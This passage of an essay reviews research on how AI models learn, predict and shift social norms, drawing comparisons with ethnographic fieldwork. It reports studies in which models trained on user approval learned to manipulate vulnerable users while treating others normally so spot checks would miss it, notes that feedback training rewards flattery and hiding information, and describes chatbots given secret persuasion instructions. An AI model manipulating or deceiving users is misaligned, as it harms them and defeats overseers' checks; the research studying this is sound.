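The archive also shows how much a fieldnote can depend on who asked the question. When MC interviewed children in the village in Taiwanese, they said they would hit back if another child hit them. When Arthur Wolf put a similar question in a classroom questionnaire in Mandarin, the only language the school allowed, they tended to choose "do nothing", the answer adults approved of. Mothers in the village forbade fighting and punished it harshly. A model that read only the questionnaires would learn the adults' norm, while one that read only MC's interviews might infer that the village expected children to retaliate. To distinguish the adults' norm from what children said they would do, a model would need a record of who asked, where and in which language.

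### Predicting what Americans find acceptable

Language models do much better at predicting how acceptable people will find an everyday act. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who had each scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

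GPT-4.5 missed the average rating by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, closer than any of the 555 participants came with their own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of the participants, even after the team rounded the models' answers to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give.

But the people and the models had different tasks, because the people were giving their own opinions. Suppose ten people rate singing on a bus at 2 and another ten rate it at 8. The average is 5, so all twenty miss it by 3 points, even if they all know that opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, although nobody gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues argued that the comparison is still fair, because people who rate an act are mostly reporting what they think their society expects.

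*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a later paper by much the same team, gave people and models the same task. This time, 320 people also estimated the average American ratings, and the six models tested still clearly beat the average person. The models made similar mistakes, so averaging their answers helped little, and agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. People's mistakes differed, so averaging their answers helped a great deal. Combining people with models worked best.

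The models' shared mistakes show that predicting a rating is different from grasping what an act means. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 was also about 4 points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that would disturb the service. All the models also underrated mumbling at the movies, perhaps because "mumble" sounds rude, although it is the politest way to talk during a film. Like an onlooker who can't tell a wink from a twitch, the models seem to have matched the words without working out what people would be doing.

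A model can also predict the rating correctly without capturing much about the norm. A rating doesn't show who may break the rule, what neighbours do about it, or whether they would rather not notice. Malinowski's informants would have rated affairs within the clan very low, but a perfect prediction of that rating would not have shown that people tolerated discreet ones.

### Ninety societies

Americans write a lot in English about how to behave, so their norms are probably easy to predict. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, ran a harder test using the survey reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Four models estimated the average rating of each scenario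 in each society.

| Model | Correlation with the survey within a society | Correlation with the survey across societies | Spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Average share of respondents beaten (lowest and highest society) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% | 55% (5% to 94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% | 46% (2% to 92%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% | 82% (17% to 99%) |
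| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% | 58% (4% to 99%) |

The first column of figures measures how well the models ranked the 150 scenarios from least to most acceptable within one society. They did this well, but societies agree about a lot of everyday behaviour, so a model could do well by giving the same general answers for every society. The second column compares the 90 societies on one scenario at a time, which tests whether a model can identify how they differ. All four models did poorly on this. They also understated the differences between societies, showing less than half the real spread.

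The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences when they find an act vulgar. They offer this tentatively, because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

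Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In a test on 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and increased the spread, though the spread was still smaller than the survey's. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two societies in either English or Arabic. When the team named no society, three models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second.

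The survey is an imperfect standard, since about 70% of the respondents were students and the samples weren't nationally representative. But GPT-5 did hardly any better when the team asked it specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' ratings. The results also don't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Newer models may have improved, though the four tested were all recent and had much the same weakness. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar bias in another study, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

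### A low score can mislead too

NormAd-ETI is a widely used set of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model classifies a character's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. It is sometimes given the relevant rule, sometimes a country and a broad value, and sometimes only a country's name. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that average accuracy across seven models fell from 78% when they were given the rule to 55% when they were given only the country. This looks like evidence that models know little about particular countries.

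Much of the fall comes from how the dataset's makers wrote the "neither" stories. They paired each of these stories with a rule from a different part of the world, so "neither" means that the rule doesn't apply. But in the country-only version the model never sees the rule, so it can't know that the rule is irrelevant. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65% in that version and got none of the "neither" stories right. Since the other stories make up 69.5% of the set, it must have got about

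0.653 / 0.695 ≈ 94%

of those right. This is hard to square with the weak results across 90 societies until one considers what each test asks. NormAd-ETI doesn't put the same act to every country, so a model with a good general sense of politeness may do well without knowing much about any of them.

Singh and colleagues also asked the models separately whether a rule applied and whether the character had followed it. Five small models confused the two questions. When given the rule, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call it irrelevant if the character's behaviour was unacceptable than if it was acceptable. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not show this confusion when given the rule.

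### Checklists and thick evaluations

Other critics think there is a more basic problem than badly designed questions. Developers often test "cultural alignment", or how well a model's answers fit a particular group's norms and values, by giving the model a survey and comparing its answers with those of people in a particular nation. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites evidence that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change a model's answers as much as naming a different culture does. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' answers correlated only weakly with those of real respondents.

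A national average may be the wrong target. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found enough disagreement within countries to argue against a single national label. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that people who differ in class and education can answer a values survey differently and still recognise the same culture as theirs. If so, a model could reproduce the survey's results but capture little of the culture.

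In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) criticise checklists of facts, such as where to find Singapore's Merlion statue. They think developers should study real conversations between models and their users, because a reply that suits one situation may be wrong in another. This is close to what ethnographers do, and it would test things that a checklist misses, such as whether a model can detect that a polite question is meant as a complaint.

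Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried a method of this kind on AI-generated images with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Each participant wrote prompts about familiar scenes, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the resulting images. The participants then discussed the images in four-hour workshops. The researchers didn't define a "good" representation because they wanted to learn what the participants meant by it.

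Participants judged the pictures on much more than accuracy. They drew on their experience of the places and on wider arguments about how others portray their cultures, and they formed some of their views by talking to one another. Qadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should let communities help choose what to measure. Standard tests of diversity often count skin tones, for example, which may not be how people in a given society tell groups apart. Qadri and colleagues also see a place for "thin" evaluations of details an outsider can check, such as whether the picture shows the right mosque.

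Thick evaluation is better at finding out what a test should include than at ranking models. Thirty-seven people are too few to represent three countries, and developers would need to hold new workshops for every new system. Members of a group may also prefer a description that flatters them, as some Samoans preferred Freeman's to Mead's. Community members are the best judges of whether a description insults them or misses the point of a custom, but claims about what people do still need other evidence.

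*CURE* (2025) is an attempt to combine the two approaches. It puts open-ended questions about particular social situations alongside multiple-choice ones in a standard set of tests. Developers can compare many models cheaply this way, but they have to decide in advance what counts as a good answer, whereas Qadri and colleagues left that to the participants.

### Context from a machine

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to produce thick descriptions. They argue that large institutions rely on numbers because they can't process thousands of personal accounts. A hospital counts how long patients stay and how many come back, but has no practical way to take in how an illness affected each patient's work and family. In the past, only people could write and interpret such accounts, and there were never enough anthropologists. Language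 models could now do part of this work.

Kommers and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties, including how to keep more than one interpretation open and how to combine the views of people who live a custom with those of people who study it. The Taiwanese notes suggest another, which is that a fluent interpretation can look complete when it isn't. Readers expect an average length of stay to leave things out, but a reader who had never heard of the pig festival would have no reason to doubt a paragraph about cruel children. The proposal seems safer when a model organises people's own explanations, which a reader can go back and check, than when it supplies the meaning itself.

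### Is the model an insider?

An ethnographer arrives as a stranger and may take a year to learn when she is being rude, whereas a language model may already have been trained on the community's novels, court cases, sermons and quarrels. Most of that writing wasn't meant for researchers, so the writers had less reason to perform for them. On this view, a model trained on a group's own writing is less of an outsider than any ethnographer.

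In *The Third Ambition*, Neuman and Coleman (2026) support part of this argument. They call a language model a "condensate" of human writing, a compressed record of how people argue, justify themselves and enforce norms, which social scientists can query systematically. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) go further, arguing that chatbots have picked up a good deal of "communicative competence", the ability to speak in a way that suits the culture and the occasion.

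Their example is a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. When Roose asked for its internal code name, Sydney declined, apologised and gave a reason, as a polite American would. Roose later broke the conventions himself by ignoring Sydney's questions. However, Sydney's good manners came only partly from the text it learned from, and may partly reflect its developers' own. Neuman and Coleman point out that developers train models further by rewarding polite and helpful answers, which can hide or distort what the models learned from the original text.

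The insider argument fits the American results well, because a system that predicts everyday ratings better than almost any American has learned something an ethnographer would need months to pick up. The argument fits much less well for groups that have written little. Neuman and Coleman accept that the training text favours Western, English-speaking and online populations over oral traditions and marginalised communities. Filters that remove unwanted text before training can also remove whole varieties of a language.

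For some groups, such as the Ik, most of the available text is by outsiders, so a model may mainly learn what visitors thought of them. The Wolfs' notes are also other people's accounts of the Taiwanese children. The researchers and their local assistants recorded what the children said and did, and Margery Wolf wrote most of the English text.

Even people who write a lot leave out what they take for granted. Nobody needs to write down that people may read the hymn in church. The weak results for talking and reading a newspaper fit this explanation, since people have more reason to write about a shocking kiss than about an ordinary chat. Ethnographers have an advantage here because newcomers notice small customs that locals no longer see. A model trained on a group's writing may pick up the group's knowledge but miss the customs its members overlook.

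## Do AI systems change the norms they learn?

A chatbot in daily use may change the norms its developers want it to learn, because it talks with the people who hold them. People paste its phrases into emails, ask it what to say to a landlord, and rate its answers. Developers then train the next model on text and ratings from people who have been using the last one. If the first model changed people's habits, the second will learn the changed habits as if they had always been there. Researchers at Gombe had a simpler version of this problem when they put out bananas and then recorded how chimpanzees fought around them. By contrast, no model could have changed how the children of Xia Xizhou played, because they grew up decades before any model processed text about them.

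### How a small majority becomes a large one

Imagine a town where 55% of people think a letter to a stranger should open with the stranger's first name, and 45% prefer the surname. An AI writing assistant learns that first names are more popular and uses them in every letter. Let *x* be the share of people who prefer first names. If people move a tenth of the way towards what they meet in each round, one in ten of those who still prefer surnames will switch:

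new *x* = *x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)

The share rises from 55% to 59.5% after one round, 73% after five and 84% after ten, though nobody tried to persuade anyone. The developers could repeat their survey every round and would always find the assistant using the form most people prefer.

The drift depends on the assistant turning a slight preference into a constant practice. If it used first names in 55% of letters and adjusted this figure after each survey, people would see the mix they already had and *x* would not change. The example also assumes that people see only the assistant's letters. If the assistant instead writes one letter in ten, and neighbours write the rest in whichever form they prefer, *x* grows by only 0.01(1 − *x*) a round. It reaches 59% after ten rounds and takes 103 to pass 84%, but it still approaches 100%.

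Some people might refuse to switch. If a fifth of the town always prefers surnames, *x* can't pass 80%. People might also start to dislike first names because using them sounds like a machine, or complain to anyone who uses them. The formula leaves out complaints, although they are part of what makes a preference a norm.

A mistake at the start would be harder to notice than the drift. Suppose the developers survey an unusually formal part of town, wrongly conclude that most people prefer surnames, and set the assistant to use them. After one round, the share preferring first names falls to 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%. A second survey, this time of the whole town, would find a majority for surnames and seem to confirm the first.

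### Earlier or later preferences?

By the tenth round, 84% of the town approves of the assistant's letters. It isn't obvious how much that approval should count, since the assistant helped produce it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for a single person in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

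Standard methods assume that a person's reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. *R*(θ, *a*) is the score that a person in state θ would give to action *a*. The system's actions can change θ, so its developers have to decide which θ to use when scoring those actions.

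In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would score this at −100 each time, but as a conspiracy theorist he would score it at 100. Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0, and that the system has three rounds:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system adds up | Show theories every round | Leave Bob alone |
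|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | *R*(θ at start, *a*) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob in each round | *R*(θ in that round, *a*) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | *R*(θ at end, *a*) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

Only Bob's starting judgement protects him here. Systems that recommend videos or posts often follow the second rule, because they learn from what people click on at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots to the third rule, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. This gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter people or hide information from them.

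Always using the starting judgement also causes problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and if he changed his mind it would steer him back. Retraining the system on his current preferences might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues adapted another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that always served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if he was miserable.

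Making the system shortsighted doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If it planned for only one round, a system using the second rule would leave Bob alone. But a shortsighted system may also choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later loses the user's trust. Planning further ahead can be dangerous too. Carroll and colleagues proved that in a simple model where the person can change only once, the second rule will always favour influence over a long enough period if the changed person ends up giving higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could.

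The paper compares eight rules. One uses the preferences people would have had without the system. This rules out helping them develop better preferences, and it can still lead to unwanted influence. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only plan it allows is to do nothing. Each of the eight either permits influence that people may not want or forbids too much. Because the cases are invented, they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

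We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob were a child who hates practising but will later love to play, many people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues accept that developers will have to make some judgements of this kind, and point out that people help their friends without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

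In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and their colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and treated the others normally, so a spot check could easily have missed the problem.

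In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that instead of trying to satisfy individual preferences, a system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A doctor, for instance, doesn't prescribe whatever a patient asks for. This would help Alice if the standards for an assistant covered promises made in advance. But the people who negotiate the standards will also be using the systems, so their ideas of a good assistant may change too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to the changing preferences of a whole group. The town would then face Bob's problem, with the added difficulty that its earlier and later members may be different people.

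### Sushi and Christmas

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with a writing assistant much like the imaginary one. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key. Nobody had told the model to write like an American, but the first food it suggested to the Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

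The team used the same cosine score that Xu and Hernandez used on the Taiwanese notes to measure how similar the essays were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Suggestions also moved Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to those of Americans writing alone, but moved American essays only 0.12 standard deviations closer to those of Indians writing alone.

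A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions changed more than which dishes and festivals people named. Indians writing alone about Diwali tended to describe worship and particular rituals. With suggestions, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which is accurate but would fit many other festivals.

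The evidence that people changed what they chose to write about is weaker. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions picked sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without them did. But those with suggestions were hardly more likely to pick Christmas (five of 36) than those without (three of 24).

Some convergence was inevitable, because the model supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian essays and 42% in the American ones. That difference may partly explain why the Indians' writing shifted more. The results are also less certain than they look, because the statistical tests counted every pair of essays as separate evidence even though each essay appeared in dozens of pairs. Nobody checked whether using the assistant changed how the Indians later wrote about Diwali without it.

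The feedback loop can occur even if they didn't. Agarwal and colleagues point out that developers may train later models on such essays if people publish them. A group's written record can therefore change even if its members celebrate as before, and a model that learns about the group mainly from its writing couldn't distinguish this from a change in the celebrations themselves.

### Words that people say aloud

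Researchers have studied speech to find out whether people have absorbed a model's habits, because people can't paste a phrase into a live conversation. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks. They found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both. But speakers often prepare their talks in writing, possibly with a chatbot's help.

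In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues avoided most of this problem by studying podcasts. They later extended the work to April 2026. They trained a program to pick out unscripted speech by hesitations and similar signs, which left 824,634 episodes. Then they looked for words that early versions of ChatGPT used much more than human writers did, especially "delve".

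To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT didn't favour and that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasters said "delve" about 44% more often than this estimate (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

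Use of "delve" then fell, and by the end of the study science and technology podcasters were using it about 15% less than the estimate. The decline began around the time people started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Podcasters kept up their use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which had attracted less attention. So a drift can reverse once people notice it and have a reason to mind, but that is little protection against changes that nobody notices.

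Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two words, such as "mug" or "cup". The players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and puzzles before describing new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 players noticed anything about its choice of words. However, the test came within minutes of the game, and people copy words from human partners to a similar extent. The players also had no reason to resist the chatbot's word, because saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't lower anyone's opinion of the speaker.

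Few studies have traced the whole loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) may come closest. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop and also examined real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of the conversations after new versions came out. The loop would produce such drops, but they could also occur because a new version attracts different users or changes what people use it for.

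### Eight weeks of hints

People may resist changing their opinions more than their vocabulary, but an AI system can shift their opinions considerably by arguing with them openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than championship debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

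Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only in passing and when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

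| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the topic, even after the team added economic news and conversation starters to the service. But this doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the chatbot's argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments,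 but their opinions didn't shift more than other people's.

The contrast looks somewhat larger than it is because the team measured opinions right after the open conversation, while many of the covert hints were days or weeks old. Among people whose chats had included an opportunity for a hint in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open effect.

People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. A company that used such a chatbot on its customers would risk losing some of them in exchange for a very small change in opinion.

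### From opinions to norms

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's politics through occasional hints. The weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing, so one point in eight weeks does not imply six or seven points a year. But the experiment is weaker evidence about slow changes in norms, which may not happen through argument at all.

A chatbot can bring up basic income only after someone mentions money, but its norms of politeness affect nearly every reply, including how it greets people, disagrees and apologises. People could pick up these habits without hearing an argument for them, as the players picked up "mug". Velez and colleagues also found a larger effect in a side test before the main experiment, when they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version told to present social media more favourably moved opinions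 by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a chatbot's slant can have a lasting effect when the conversation is about the subject of the slant.

People may also challenge a machine less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading it. Malinowski learned Trobriand manners because people told him when he was rude. If users don't correct a chatbot, its developers don't learn which replies are rude, and other users keep getting them.

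The experiment also couldn't measure change that spreads from person to person, because each user lived among people who mostly weren't in the study. The town shows why this matters. Take the version in which the assistant writes one letter in ten. If only one resident receives its letters, what she meets is a mix of one tenth assistant and nine tenths neighbours, of whom 55% prefer first names. Her own chance of preferring first names can never rise above

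0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 55% = 59.5%

If everyone receives the letters, the neighbours change too. After ten rounds, the lone user is at 58% and the town is at 59%. After a hundred, the lone user has risen only to 59.5%, while the town has reached 84%. A short trial on scattered users would therefore look reassuring whether or not the town would change.

To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare whole communities that use an assistant with similar ones that don't, over years. Communities that don't are becoming hard to find. Yakura and colleagues warn that human language is no longer independent of what the models produce, since even people who never use a chatbot hear from those who do. Primatologists had the same difficulty when they compared killings in 18 chimpanzee communities, because researchers were watching all of them.

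## Which lessons can AI developers use, and where does the comparison fail?

Developers can't stop their chatbots from influencing the people whose norms they want to learn, but they can copy some of the methods fieldworkers use to avoid misreading or harming people. Researchers have already tried several of these methods, mostly in short or small studies.

### Asking as well as watching

Fieldworkers compare what people do with what they say. An AI company has plenty of evidence of what people do with its product, because it has records of their use. To gather more evidence of what people say, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude interview them. Anthropic (2025) describes a test on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Researchers set the goals and edited an interview plan that Claude had drafted. Claude then interviewed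 each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers, and helped analyse the transcripts.

In the interviews, 65% of people described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks, and 35% described it as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a more even split, with Claude helping users with 47% of tasks and doing 49% for them. This looks like the gap Malinowski found between what Trobrianders said about exogamy and what they did, but the two sets of figures come from different people, and the records wouldn't show any changes users made to Claude's output after the chat ended. Comparing each person's answers with their own records, with their permission, would be a much better test.

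Some of the most useful evidence came from contradictions within the interviews. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described times when the AI made the creative decisions. The interviews also showed what people hide about their use of AI, and from whom. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI.

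Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at least 5 out of 7, but people can enjoy an interview without being frank in it. They also knew that an AI was asking them about AI.

In December 2025 Anthropic repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, and *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages. Many began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some who had wanted to automate their emails said they wanted more time with their families, which a record of their emails would not have shown. Still, people who are asked for a deeper reason will usually supply one, and nobody checked whether these users did spend more time with their families. One student in Japan felt that Claude was deciding how much they relied on it, and added that "even what I just said doesn't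 feel like my own opinion". The study also left out everyone who avoids Claude, whose objections might be the most informative.

Other tools fill in answers that people never gave. Remesh, a platform for group interviews, lets up to 1,000 people answer a question and vote on a few of one another's answers. An algorithm then predicts how each person would have voted on the rest. Walsh and Pallas-Brink explain in *The Ethnographer in the Machine* that a score of 63% means that 63% of participants are predicted to agree. Walsh works for Remesh, and both are confident the predictions are accurate if people vote truthfully, but a reader could easily mistake the score for a count. Malinowski separated what he saw, what people told him and what he inferred, and it would be sensible for these tools to do the same.

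### Letting people correct the account

Villagers told Malinowski when he was being rude, and in *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to get similar corrections for chatbots from groups that developers seldom consult. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, each group made up of women, Latino people, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Experts on abuse aimed at each group first listed the typical themes of that abuse. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on those themes and picked out the ambiguous ones, because plainly harmless replies would have given people little to discuss. Participants rated how appropriate each conversation was, explained their ratings, and discussed the conversations for 90 minutes. The team turned the participants' comments into rules, which experts on the communities reviewed.

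The team asked about particular conversations, and so avoided the vague answers that Malinowski got when he asked about principles. But an ethnographer would not call these groups communities. The women, for example, had been chosen to differ in age, income and where they lived, and had no shared way of life in which they corrected one another. They could explain what offended them, but the researchers couldn't watch how a community deals with an offender. Bergman and colleagues also warn that participation can be extractive, when a developer uses people's time to improve a product that mainly benefits the developer. They paid each participant $150, which is reasonable for an evening's work but gives nobody a say in whether a company adopts the rules.

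People can also correct an AI system's account of themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), researchers had an AI system infer people's values from their conversations with a chatbot. Participants then read four responses to each of five dilemmas and rated how much each was "like me", without knowing where the responses came from. One came from an AI imitating the participant, one from an AI playing their opposite, one from an AI using values they had reported, and one from an AI with a random personality. The opposite is a useful check because someone who accepts any pleasant description might rate it highly too.

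When the AI's assessment differed from a participant's own, the researchers asked whether the AI was wrong or the participant had a blind spot. Either is possible, and an insider's account can mislead, as the Trobrianders' account of exogamy did.

### Recording reasons with values

An ethnographer who writes only that a people value honesty hasn't said much, because honesty may mean admitting doubt to one person and speaking from the heart to another. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) tried to record values in more detail. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each chose a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework or what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do.

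GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how the chatbot should respond. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had lived by the value. It recorded the result on a "values card", which lists what the person pays attention to when choosing, except things that matter only as a means to something else. 97% of participants ended up with a card, which they could edit.

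To connect the cards, the team had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether each person had become wiser. When most said yes, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second, labeled with the situation it applied to. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The team ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. Suppose people agree that understanding why the boy refuses is wiser than strict discipline, and that giving him some responsibility is wiser still. Each of the last two values has one arrow pointing to it, so counting arrows gives a tie. In PageRank, a value also passes on part of its own score. If each value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its total, the scores are

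discipline = 1

understanding = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

responsibility = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57

The method ranks responsibility above discipline even if nobody compared the two directly, because it assumes that such judgements can be chained together. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research. They hoped the method would let relevant experience count for more, and the abortion case offers a single encouraging example. The value most often expressed by people who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

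*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as finding that 89% of participants thought both the process and the output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. The original question was narrower. Participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. They had not seen how a chatbot trained on the graph would behave, because the team had not yet trained one.

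The stories are a bigger weakness, because Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom and then asked people whether it was one. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Testing equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction would show how much the stories affect people's answers.

Participants were about as likely to choose a card written for a different question (38.3% of the time) as one written for their own (38.2%). The team took this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it might also mean that the cards were vague enough to suit almost any question.

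The method may also make people seem to agree more than they do. Someone who began with "Abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping the girl find a trusted mentor, which a supporter of abortion rights could also endorse. Participants didn't seem to feel misrepresented, since those who began with slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else, but they still disagreed about abortion. So although the cards are a good guide to how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl, they are a poor guide to what the law should be. Gellner's charitable ethnographer made a similar mistake when she explained away a disagreement about who deserved to be called "boble".

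Edelman and colleagues, who include Klingefjord, want to extend this approach to companies, markets and governments. Their term for it, "thick models of value", comes from thick description. A record of preferences can't distinguish a person who scrolls through a social network all evening because she enjoys her friends' news from one who can't stop. A thick model would record what she thinks friendship involves, which would make it harder for a company to count an evening's scrolling as friendship. They describe such models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples, so the moral graph is much of the evidence that they can work.

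### Collecting less and sharing control

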